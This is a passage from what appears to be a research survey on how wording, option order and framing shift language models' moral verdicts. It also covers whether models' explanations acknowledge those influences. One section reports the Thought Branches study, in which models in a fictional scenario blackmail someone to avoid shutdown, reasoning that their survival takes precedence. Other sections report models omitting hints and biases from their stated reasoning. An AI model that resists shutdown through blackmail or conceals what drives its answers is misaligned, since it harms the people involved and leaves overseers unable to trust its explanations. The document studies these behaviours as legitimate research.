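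Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied how a sentence meant to express equality can suggest the opposite. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" states that the two groups are equal, but it treats boys as the standard. In their first experiment, 597 American adults read a report of equal math results that used either this wording or the same wording with girls and boys swapped. They then chose which group was naturally more skilled and named the part of the report that had influenced them most. The table shows the percentage who chose boys.

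| Participants | "Girls are as good as boys" | "Boys are as good as girls" |
|---|---|---|
| Did not cite the comparison as influential | 77 | 35 |
| Cited the comparison as influential | 51 | 29 |

Holmes and colleagues used a separate test to see whether people were drawing an inference about the writer. Participants read about journalists and two invented groups, and had to work out which sentence a journalist with a certain prejudice would write, or which prejudice a sentence reflected. Those whose answer about math had followed the report's wording got 80 percent of these questions right, and the others got 70 percent. The difference is modest, but it appeared again in later experiments and remained when the researchers controlled for other social and reasoning skills.

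People who cited the comparison were less affected by it, although they were no worse at the journalist test. Holmes and colleagues think that many of them noticed the suggestion that boys are better and rejected it. In a version about children from Montana and Wyoming, where there was no stereotype to reject, citing the comparison made no clear difference. The evidence that people deliberately rejected the suggestion is indirect, since it relies on the reasons they gave afterward.

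These results also show how an inference about a speaker can mislead. The report gave evidence from about seven million students that girls and boys did equally well. A reader who concluded that boys are better gave more weight to a hint about the writer's assumptions than to that evidence. A model could make the same mistake if it correctly guesses what a user thinks and then treats the user's opinion as a fact about the case.

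### Option order and the wording of the question

When a user asks a model a moral question, the wording may reveal something about the case or only something about the user. A fact about the case can change which act is right. The user's opinion is much weaker evidence of which act is right, unless it rests on facts the user left out. In an experiment, the wording usually reveals neither, because a researcher wrote both versions and gave both to the model.

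A user who asks, "Should I freeze my friend's account or let him gamble?" may have started with the option they prefer or the one they thought of first. The order is therefore a slight clue to the user's opinion, but not to what would be best for the friend. If a coin flip determined the order, it would not be a clue to the user's opinion either.

The models' choices don't look like inferences about the user. Some models favor the first option and others the last, although they presumably learned from many of the same habits of speech. In Oh and Demberg's experiment, changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to letters also reversed many choices, although labels carry even less information about the user than the order of the options does.

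The order of arguments in a conversation can give the listener relevant information, because a user who gives a reason for acting and then, in a new message, a reason against it may have changed their mind. Tennant and colleagues found that models gave more weight to the later argument, which could be sensible with a real user. But their simulated users presented the arguments in both orders, so the order carried no such information.

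Asking "Do you approve?" rather than "Do you oppose?" may also hint at what the user expects to hear. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) studied a similar hint in questions that name a possible answer. In one example, someone wants to file a small claim against a store chain, and the model has to identify the area of law. The question can name the correct category ("Is this a courts question?") or a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?").

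Kim and colleagues tested nine open models and found that a model could do well on individual questions while almost never answering every version of the same case correctly. Here the facts in the prompt determine the answer, so a user's apparent guess is a poor reason to change it. A user's opinion is no better informed in a moral dilemma, although relying on it is more tempting because there is often no agreed answer.

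Deference to the user also doesn't explain most of Huang's results. If the verb in a question hints at the user's view, a deferential model should say "yes" to both "Do you oppose this?" and "Do you approve?" Several Claude models tended to say "no" to both. GPT-5.6 Luna affirmed both, but mainly when letters or other labels replaced "yes" and "no," which didn't change the hint. Biases toward particular words and answers explain the results better.

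### Acting or not acting

Action and omission versions of a dilemma differ in more than wording. The friend who is about to euthanize the deer has already made a decision, and so has whoever introduced an existing policy. A model could reasonably count these decisions as evidence. McKenzie and colleagues make a similar point about default options, which people may take as a recommendation from whoever set them.

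This evidence about what is right remains even when a researcher assigns the versions at random, because in the story the friend has still made a decision and the policy is still in force. To remove the evidence, the story would have to say that the decision was arbitrary, for example that officials drew lots to choose between two equally supported policies. If a model still preferred whichever policy was in force, that preference would have to rest on something else, such as the expense or disruption of changing it. The moral distinction between doing and allowing harm could also still matter, since it doesn't depend on anyone's earlier judgment.

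Cheung and colleagues' reversed questions are different because the situation stays the same. When a roommate needs help during an important call, a user who asks "Should I stay on the call?" may be more inclined to stay than one who asks "Should I leave and help?" The wording reveals something about the user, but the roommate needs help just as much either way.

### Gains and losses

Gain-loss wording is the kind of framing from which a listener can most plausibly draw a legitimate inference. Suppose a real user asks about a medical treatment, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, and mentions the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. The user may have heard that other treatments work better, or may be especially afraid of this one failing. Both possibilities are relevant to advice about the user's own health, and they would support the greater caution that models showed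 under loss wording.

The inference doesn't hold in the experiment, because Zhang and colleagues wrote every scenario in both versions. But the prompts didn't reveal this, so a cautious answer could have been reasonable. The test measured whether advice depends on wording, and it can't show whether the answers reflected a sensible inference about the user.

One result weakly suggests that the models were not inferring the user's worries from the tone. Telling them to work out both probabilities and ignore the tone removed only about a third of the changes in their recommendations. An implicature should be easy to cancel, so a model that was only guessing at the user's worries could have stopped when told to. However, people in Ghasemi and colleagues' experiments also often remained sensitive to wording after it had become less informative, so the result doesn't rule out a learned habit of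 inference.

A frame gives the listener less information when a moral dilemma has certain outcomes. If a prompt says that pulling a lever will leave five people alive and one dead, the listener has no usual death rate to infer from the wording. A user who writes "kill one" instead of "save five" probably disapproves of pulling the lever, but this is an opinion on the question the model was asked to judge. The user has no extra facts about an invented trolley.

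The wording may also indicate that the prompt is part of an experiment. gpt-oss-120B showed a large framing effect when the prompt named the experiment, but Bose could not tell whether the model was reproducing a learned response or reacting to signs of a test. In either case, the wording would give information about the researcher but none relevant to the decision.

### The narrator's viewpoint

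Someone who writes "my girlfriend asked me for tea" is a party to the conflict. They know their own motives, but they may leave out facts that make them look bad. A model could therefore have good reason to treat a first-person account differently from a neutral report, because who is speaking affects which facts the model should believe, and so which verdict is right.

When a program converts a first-person account to the third person, the selection of facts stays the same, so a reader who knew about the conversion would be equally cautious about both versions. Without that knowledge, a reader might think a neutral witness had written the third-person version and trust it more. The models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study had no information about the conversion, so some of the verdicts that changed with viewpoint could reflect a reasonable but false inference about who wrote the account.

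A model with that belief would judge the narrator more harshly in the first person, where the account deserves more suspicion. Isley and colleagues found almost no average difference in three newer models. These models therefore seem unlikely to consistently discount a narrator's story, although opposite shifts in different posts could cancel out. Changes to what the narrator says, such as the line of self-defense that turned verdicts against the boyfriend, are a stronger clue to character than a change of pronoun.

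### What tests on models have and have not covered

Models can adjust their answers to how reliable a source seems, which they would need to do to use frames sensibly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave factual multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They then took the questions each model had answered correctly, added a claim that a certain wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim.

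A claim from an expert or a reference work changed the models' answers far more often than the same claim from the user. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to adopt the source's. The results changed little when only an independent grader, rather than the user, would see the reply, so a wish to please the reader does not explain them well.

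The same study found that models which resist users' suggestions also tend to resist good evidence. On a set of questions, half of which the models had originally answered incorrectly, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and a trustworthy source's 27 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 and 98 percent of the time. Similarly, a model made to ignore all wording could become worse at noticing when a user's wording matters.

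But models don't respond only to evidence. Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. *BASIL* (2025) uses the same comparison to separate deference to the user from the ordinary use of a belief as evidence. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which also used factual questions, models most readily followed an opinion phrased as one they shared with the user ("we think"), though this phrasing adds no evidence that the opinion is true.

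*SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models agreed with users more after statements than after questions, and more when the user spoke in the first person. A statement shows more commitment than a question, so part of the extra agreement after statements could be reasonable.

Social cues that contain no claim can still influence models. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five open models two conflicting instructions, for example one to argue that remote work improves productivity and another to argue that it reduces productivity. Without a cue, the models usually tried to do both. When one instruction followed a phrase about an emergency or the user's authority, they more often obeyed only that one. Geng and colleagues don't necessarily consider this a flaw, because people respond to such cues too. Urgency can be a good reason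 to do one task first, although it isn't evidence that remote work improves productivity.

These experiments all vary a claim, its source or its tone. None of the studies of moral verdicts discussed so far told the model who chose between two equivalent frames, or why. An experiment could present each gain-loss pair with different information about how the wording was chosen. The table shows how much the verdicts in the two frames would be expected to differ under two explanations.

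| What the prompt says | If the model learns from the speaker's choice | If the words influence the model directly |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the wording | Clear difference | Clear difference |
| A coin decided which wording the user would send | Little beyond the noise floor | About the same |
| Someone who gains if the user makes a bad choice wrote it | Smaller or reversed | About the same |
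| The user chose the wording, and the usual success rate is stated | Smaller | About the same |

Mentioning a coin might itself change a model's verdict by making the prompt look suspicious, so a control prompt should say that a coin decided something irrelevant, such as the greeting. The same design would work for option order, the verb in the question and the narrator's viewpoint. To compare action with omission, the coin would have to decide what was already under way in the story.

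If the difference disappeared in the coin condition, that would be good evidence that the model had been inferring something about the speaker. If it remained, the result would be less clear, because people often fail to adjust when a speaker had little choice of words. Leong's basketball experiment suggests a further test for that case. One copy of the model would read a framed description and estimate the usual success rate. Another copy would receive that estimate with both probabilities stated, then give its advice. If the second copy's advice changed in the same way as advice based on the framed description, an inference about the usual success rate would be enough to explain the effect.

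## Testing whether a shift is systematic and whether the explanation mentions it

If a model says "yes" to freezing the gambler's account under one wording and "no" under another, the cause may be the wording or chance. A test with four steps can separate these possibilities and then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the wording:

1. Put each version of the case to the model many times, in separate conversations with the same settings. Alternate the versions, so that any change in the service over time affects both.
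2. Compare the difference between the versions with the variation among answers to the same version.
3. Repeat this with many cases, after deciding what would count as a shift in the same direction.
4. Where the verdicts shifted, search the reasoning for any sign that the wording mattered.

### One case with 20 answers per frame

Suppose the model says "yes" in 14 of 20 conversations under frame A and in 7 of 20 under frame B. The difference between the two shares is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. With so few answers, chance alone can produce a sizable difference. The standard error measures how large such chance errors typically are:

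SE = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 20) ≈ 0.15

The difference is 2.4 times its standard error, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.64. The frame therefore probably matters, but the effect could be very small or very large. An exact calculation gives slightly weaker evidence. Randomly splitting the 40 answers into two groups of 20 would produce a gap at least this large about 5.6 percent of the time.

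Many studies count disagreements instead of comparing shares. If the true shares were 0.70 and 0.35, two answers to the same frame would disagree about 44 percent of the time, and answers to different frames 56 percent of the time. For a question with two possible verdicts, the gap between these rates is always the square of the shift:

disagreement between frames − average disagreement within frames = (p_A − p_B)²

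Here, a shift of 35 percentage points in the share of "yes" adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to the disagreement rate. A 10-point shift would add only 0.01. Comparing same-frame with cross-frame disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues did, therefore works well for detecting large shifts but can easily miss small ones.

The counts of 14 and 7 are fairly good evidence that the wording changed this model's answers to this dilemma. They don't show which word was responsible, or whether other dilemmas would shift the same way. Collecting 80 answers per frame would halve the standard error, but the result would still apply to only one dilemma. The evidence is weaker if the researcher chose this dilemma because of its large gap. Among 100 dilemmas in which the frame had no effect, around five could show a gap this large by chance, so a dilemma chosen for its gap needs a second test with new answers.

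Bose collected about 160 answers per condition, enough to estimate each rate to within 6 to 8 points, but called the larger framing effect in the invented scenario only suggestive because it rested on one pair of scenarios. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* has 1.35 million answers, which make the estimate for each dilemma stable, but they cover only 18 dilemmas. Huang therefore calculated margins of error by repeatedly drawing sets of dilemmas at random from those 18, allowing repeats, and recalculating the result each time.

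### Three patterns across cases

Researchers can distinguish three patterns when they test many cases. The table shows invented shifts in the share of "yes" answers for four dilemmas, each tested twice with 200 answers per frame. With this many answers, the chance error in each shift is typically about 0.05.

| Pattern | Test | Gambler | Deer | Debt | Colleague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
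| Variation between identical prompts | First | +0.04 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| | Second | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shifts that recur within a case | First | +0.35 | −0.30 | +0.25 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| | Second | +0.32 | −0.34 | +0.28 | −0.26 | 0.00 |
| Directional shift | First | +0.20 | +0.35 | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| | Second | +0.24 | +0.31 | +0.12 | +0.33 | +0.25 |

Changing the frame across a set of dilemmas can produce three patterns. In the first, the frame has no effect, and the small differences between verdicts change unpredictably when the researcher repeats the test. In the second, the frame reliably changes the verdict in each dilemma, but in different directions, so the changes cancel out and a researcher who looked only at the average would miss them. In the third, the frame shifts the verdict in the same direction in every dilemma.

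Real data usually mix all three. The observed shift in case c is

d_c = μ + δ_c + e_c

where μ is the shift common to all cases, δ_c is the extra shift peculiar to this case, and e_c is chance. The average of d_c estimates μ. To find out how much the case-specific shifts vary, researchers can take the variance of d_c across cases and subtract the part that chance would produce. Huang did something similar with the rating scales, subtracting the variation among repeated answers from the variation among equivalent question forms. Engineers use the same method to separate a measuring instrument's random error from differences between the people using it.

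Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021), a book about inconsistent human judgment, draws similar distinctions. *Occasion noise* is the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times, which corresponds to variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. *Pattern noise* arises when judges differ in which cases they treat more harshly. If each frame is considered a judge, the stable part of pattern noise corresponds to shifts that recur within a case. *Bias* is an average error in one direction, so it resembles a directional shift. However, an error implies a correct answer, and a gap between two frames doesn't show which frame is closer to it. The gap also resembles *level noise*, in which one judge is harsher than another on average.

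A few cases that move the same way are weak evidence of a directional shift. If each case were equally likely to move up or down, four cases would all move the same way one time in eight, and ten cases one time in 512. Zhang and colleagues used a more sensitive test based on the same idea. They randomly reversed the sign of each scenario's difference many times and checked how often the average was as large as the real one. Risk ratings were higher under loss wording, and the random reversals almost never produced an average as large as that increase. The average moved in the same direction in all seven models.

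Whether shifts count as going in the same direction depends on what the researcher measures. A model that favors the first option shifts consistently toward that position, but if the options are in random order, its verdicts shift toward no particular moral view. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, found a similar contrast. They told nine models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, that experts or most people favored a certain answer to a moral question. When an answer matched the benchmark's label and the cue went against it, the models abandoned it 37.1 percent of the time. They corrected a mismatched answer 36.8 percent of the time when the cue matched the label. The cues thus moved answers toward the cued option without making the answers more accurate on average. The similar rates are not very surprising, because the models' original answers matched the labels only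 50.3 percent of the time, about as often as guesses would.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits to Reddit posts changed verdicts about equally in all directions. This rules out a large directional shift, but the flips could still be chance or shifts specific to certain posts, because each model judged each edited post only once. Changes to the request, by contrast, moved 1,715 verdicts from blaming the narrator to clearing them and only 395 the other way.

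### What counts as mentioning a frame

After establishing a shift, researchers can check whether the model's explanations mention the frame. In the worked example, the model answered "yes" 14 times under frame A and 7 times under frame B. If frame A only pushed answers toward "yes", it caused about half of the 14. Even if the explanations mentioned the frame every time it mattered, only about half of those 14 would mention it. A single explanation that doesn't mention the frame is therefore weak evidence that the model's explanations omit its influence, and researchers need to measure how often the frame is mentioned across many answers.

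Researchers also need to decide what counts as a mention. A model can repeat a detail from the prompt, note that it might be influential, or give it as a reason for the verdict. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) counts only the last.

Most research on whether explanations mention an influence uses hints, such as a note that a professor favors answer B. A hint is separate from the question, so it is easy to recognize in the model's reasoning. A frame is harder to recognize because it is part of how the prompt describes the case. Suppose a model advises against a treatment because "a 40 percent chance of failure is high". This explanation includes a relevant fact in the prompt's words, but no acknowledgment that the wording affected the advice. A clear acknowledgment would be, for example, "this sounds worse because you mentioned failure". Researchers who count any reference to failure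 as a mention will get a much higher rate than those who require such an acknowledgment.

### Hints that models leave out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), an early study on factual and logical questions, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. To remove such influences, Chua, Rees and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason the same way with and without a biasing cue in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). Training on one type of cue reduced biased reasoning by 86 percent on new tasks, and by an average of 37 percent for other types of cue.

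Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that reason at length report more of what influences their answers by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Their main result, as summarized in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), was that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models and found higher rates, from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. The rates also varied with the type of hint, as the next table shows.

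| Hint pointing to a wrong answer | Acknowledged when it changed the answer (%) |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 |
| A tag in the prompt gives it as the correct answer | 69.9 |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4 |

These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of influential hints in Young's study, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. For the figures in the table, a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. With a different procedure that began with a keyword search, the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3 percent instead of 53.9 percent.

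The result also depends on whether researchers check a model's reasoning or its final answer. By a keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. A user who sees only the final explanation may therefore miss an influence that is explicit in the reasoning.

One of Young's cues, which was close to a framing effect, added no text but reordered the options so that a preselected wrong answer always came first. Models switched to that answer in only 186 of about 6,000 attempts, and some of those switches may be due to chance, because each model answered each version once. Young left this cue out of the analysis of whether models mentioned the cues, because there was no added text to search for. Most of what researchers know about unmentioned influences therefore comes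 from cues that are easier to quote than option order.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mentioned hints without being asked in 20.7 percent of trials. This rate is not comparable with those above because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect. When asked afterward whether they had noticed a hint, the models answered yes 99.4 percent of the time. Mehta concludes that they had noticed the hints but chose not to report them. However, the models could have first found the hint when the question prompted them to look for it.

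Telling models to look for hints raised the rate of reported hints to 100 percent, but it also produced apparent reports in 68.2 percent of control trials, which contained no hint. The true rate of false reports may be lower, because Mehta counted any reply containing words such as "hint" or "notice", which would include "I notice no hints". The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and led models to follow the misleading hints more often.

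### Plausible arguments for contradictory answers

Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has added a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of factual questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" The correct answer is "yes" for exactly one question in each pair.

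For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" 126 times out of 200. One of these incorrect answers included the argument that comparing the latitudes of places on different continents is not meaningful. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but the two apply different standards to the same comparison.

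Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and counted a pair of questions only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean toward "yes" or toward "no" overall, and it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. These conditions exclude many chance differences and shifts with no common direction. They were met by 13.5 percent of pairs for GPT-4o mini, 7.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small budget for extended reasoning. When the researchers collected 100 answers per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of only 76 percent of the pairs still qualified.

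Some models stated different facts to support different answers, for example by giving the same film different release dates. This suggests that they were biased toward "yes" or "no" first and produced an argument afterward. The order of the names may instead have changed which facts the models recalled. Arcuschin and colleagues favor the first explanation, partly because they found signs of the bias inside a model before its reasoning began, but they call the evidence preliminary.

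This is the factual counterpart of the yes-no bias in moral dilemmas. The moral version may be harder to detect, because a model can defend opposite verdicts without stating anything false, by emphasizing loyalty in one answer and honesty in the other.

### Automatic searches for unmentioned influences

All these studies tested influences that researchers had thought of in advance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search. A language model reads a small sample of cases and suggests features that might affect decisions. It then writes two versions of each case, one that emphasizes the feature and one that removes it. A statistical test compares how many decisions flip in each direction, since chance should produce roughly equal numbers. The program reports an unmentioned influence if the imbalance is too large for chance and the model being tested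 cites the feature in no more than 30 percent of the responses from flipped pairs.

The study tested seven models on decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applicants, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one and an acceptable risk for the other.

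The finding closest to a framing effect is that two Gemma 3 models approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 points more often when the application sounded more formal, and usually didn't cite its tone. Lenders might see formality as weak evidence of reliability, so even this shift in tone may change more than the wording.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor certain features and, in some cases, to hide that it did so. The method found 85 percent of the hidden biases and never reported one that the model stated openly. But it can only find influences that its language model suggests.

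The 30 percent threshold can also label an influence as unmentioned when the model cites it every time it matters. Suppose that, among 1,000 pairs, 100 decisions flip toward approval and 60 toward rejection. If chance caused 60 flips in each direction, the feature caused only 40 of the 160. A model that cited the feature in just those 40 pairs would cite it in 25 percent of flipped pairs, so the program would still report an unmentioned influence. Asking for several answers to each version would show how many of the flips are due to chance.

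### Moral reasoning remains almost unchecked

Very few studies examine whether models mention option order, omission or loss wording when they reason about moral cases. Lee and colleagues came close by searching the models' step-by-step reasoning for ethical principles. They didn't search for statements such as "the transfer is already scheduled, so I would leave it alone", so their data can't show how often models cited the existing course of events as a reason.

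Zhang and colleagues collected a short explanation with every recommendation, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva did the same for verdicts on Reddit posts, but neither study reports how often the explanations mentioned the frame. Outside moral dilemmas, *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) included order and position among its cues and found that models mentioned subtle cues less often than explicit ones. It would be reasonable to expect the same of moral frames, but we can't estimate a rate from the hint studies, because how often models mentioned a cue varied so much with the model, the cue and the counting method.

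### Mentions without influence, and influence without mentions

A model can give a reason that has little effect on what it does. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI system can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The models' reasoning sometimes included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." The researchers removed these sentences, had the models continue from that point many times, and kept the continuations in which the idea did not return. The rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect. If a model explains a moral verdict by saying "because you mentioned the deaths first," researchers would need to run the same kind of check before treating that as the cause.

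An explanation can also omit a real influence without any sign that the model is hiding it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation is always a summary, so it may omit a cause and still describe much of the reasoning correctly. They tested three small models on factual questions with a professor's hint and sampled many explanations for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint was close to 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50 percent for the other two models.

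This shows that the model was often able to mention the hint, but not that it usually did. If each explanation had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 explanations would mention it 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a user who read only one would usually see no mention. Sampling more explanations made little difference when the hint was a tag in the prompt or a visual mark beside the answer, so incomplete summaries explain some omissions less well than others.

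Macar and colleagues studied how an unmentioned hint affects a model's reasoning. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a certain wrong answer. For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence, placed each fragment after the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The model gave the wrong answer more often as the fragments got longer, and the increase was usually gradual.

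Some of this rise would occur without a hint, because any argument for an answer makes that answer more likely as the argument develops. But the hint also made the model write "Wait" 30 percent less often across all the samples, which this effect can't explain. The model often writes "Wait" before rechecking its argument. This kind of influence works through many small choices about what to recall and what to recheck, so there may be no single step at which the model could have reported it.

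## Whether an unmentioned frame effect is a hidden influence or noise

Suppose a man learns that a friend with a gambling addiction is about to bet the last of his savings, and uses the friend's password to freeze the friend's bank account. A model judges whether the man acted wrongly. Under one frame, it condemns him in 80 of 100 conversations, usually saying that he violated his friend's autonomy and trust. Under another, it condemns him in only 30, and usually excuses him on the grounds that he protected someone who couldn't control himself. The model never mentions the wording in its explanations.

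These numbers are invented, but a gap of 50 points with 100 answers per frame is far too large to be chance. People who call such an effect noise therefore mean that it comes from something irrelevant to the case, not that it is random variation between identical prompts. They think an evaluator should average it out and not count it among the model's reasons. Others call it a hidden influence because they think the model's explanation misleads the reader by leaving it out.

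### The case for a hidden influence

Demaree-Cotton says that a frame determines a person's belief if changing only the frame would have led them to form an inconsistent belief. In the gambling case, the frame accounts for at least 50 of the 80 condemnations, because only 30 occur without it. Yet the model's explanations suggest that violating the friend's autonomy was enough to make the act wrong. The violation was just as great under the other frame, where the model usually excused the act.

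A reader who wants to know what would have changed the verdict may therefore focus on whether the friend had agreed to the freeze in advance, when a different wording would have been enough.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example with the same structure. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations usually cited skills, personality or age, but never gender. Matton and colleagues argue that leaving gender out implies it played no part, which can give users false confidence in the answer.

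Arcuschin and colleagues say that an influence the model doesn't mention weakens oversight, whether or not the omission is deliberate. They also argue that small effects matter when a model makes many decisions. A shift of 4 percentage points would change about 40,000 of every million decisions.

Someone who knows about the effect can also exploit it. If the man wants approval for the freeze, he can choose the wording that usually gets it and show his friend the answer. The friend would see a respectable moral argument and no sign that the wording had mattered. People can benefit from the effect without knowing about it, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that verdicts may come to depend on how skillfully people present their side.

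### The case for noise

A teacher may grade essays more harshly late in the evening, but the hour isn't one of the teacher's reasons for the grade. Similarly, the order of two answer options may affect a model's verdict on freezing an account, but it isn't a reason for or against freezing it that the model can weigh, as it can weigh the friend's autonomy against his savings.

No explanation can name every cause. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explanation is detailed enough if an outsider can use it to predict the model's answer. The stated reasons may affect the answer even when something unmentioned helped to select them.

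They used much the same test as Macar and colleagues. They took reasoning that a hint had shaped but that didn't mention the hint, and added it to the same question without the hint. If the hinted answer became more likely, the reasoning must have carried part of the hint's effect. This happened in all three small models they tested when the hint was a professor's opinion. When the hint was a tag containing the answer, most of its effect bypassed the written reasoning. The results are somewhat uncertain because the program that checked for mentions of the hint missed about two-thirds of them, so some of the reasoning may have mentioned it.

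The same test would work for the gambling case. A researcher could take the reasoning the model gave when it excused the man and place it after the wording that usually leads the model to condemn him. If the model still excused him, its stated reasons would be influencing the verdict. If it condemned him, they would look more like a justification added afterward.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the explanations in their study as rationalizations that depend on the verdict. But their standard prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so under any frame the explanation could not have influenced the verdict.

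Another argument for the noise view is that a prompt has countless features that could slightly change the answer, and listing them all would be useless. Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, argue that explanations should mention important factors more often than unimportant ones. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) treats an explanation as a test for influential factors, with a true positive rate and a false positive rate. An explanation that mentions everything includes every real influence but also every factor that had no effect, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. On this view, a margin of error would be more informative than an explanation that mentions the frame.

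The usual margin of error would be misleading here. If a researcher repeated only the first wording 100 times, the 95 percent interval for the condemnation rate would run from about 72 to 88 percent. The verdict would look firm, although another wording lowers the rate to 30 percent. An informative margin has to cover variation across wordings as well as across repeated answers.

In 37.9 percent of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after trivial edits but changed when the viewpoint changed. The more a model's answers varied when it was given the original post repeatedly, the more often rewrites changed its verdict, but the correlation was only moderate, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Repeating a question can therefore reveal some verdicts that a rewrite would change, but it misses many others.

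### When the wording only tips a close call

An intermediate view is that the stated reasons do affect the verdict, but the frame determines it when those reasons are nearly balanced. Suppose the model's reasons for condemning the man have a combined strength of 5.0 and its reasons for excusing him 5.2. A frame that adds 0.5 to the case against him changes the verdict. If the reasons for excusing him had a strength of 8, the same frame would not change it.

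In the close case, "he violated his friend's autonomy" correctly states what counts against the man. But it poorly explains why the model condemned him instead of excusing him, because the model gave that consideration the same weight under both frames. The explanation leaves out how close the decision was.

There is good evidence that frames matter most in close cases. Option order, omission and yes-or-no wording all changed more verdicts when models had weak preferences.

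In Huang's formula, the answer word can reverse the more likely verdict whenever its effect is larger than the model's stance. The susceptibility estimates in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* suggest that how close a case must be for this to happen depends on the model.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning, the push was about 0.1, which could reverse the verdict only for acts rated within one point of their alternatives on a ten-point scale. Most people would call those near-ties. In some other models, the push reached about 0.4. The wording could then reverse which verdict was more likely even if the model rated freezing the account at 7 and leaving it alone at 4. A three-point difference is a clear preference, so calling the wording a tie-breaker would understate its influence.

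Even if the near-tie view is right, a consistent pull can still do harm. If a model always resolves close cases against the person who intervened, it will judge many such people more harshly than the reasons support, even though each verdict is defensible by itself.

### If the wording carried relevant information

A user might write that the friend had a 40 percent chance of losing everything, rather than a 60 percent chance of keeping his savings, because the friend has been losing for months. The model could then reasonably treat the wording as evidence and judge the freeze more leniently.

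McKenzie and colleagues set a useful condition for this defense. The wording must reveal something that both leads people to choose it and justifies the listener's response. A long losing streak meets this condition because it could explain why the user mentioned losses and would also support stopping the next bet. A user's habit of writing gloomily could explain the wording too, but it has no bearing on whether the freeze was right.

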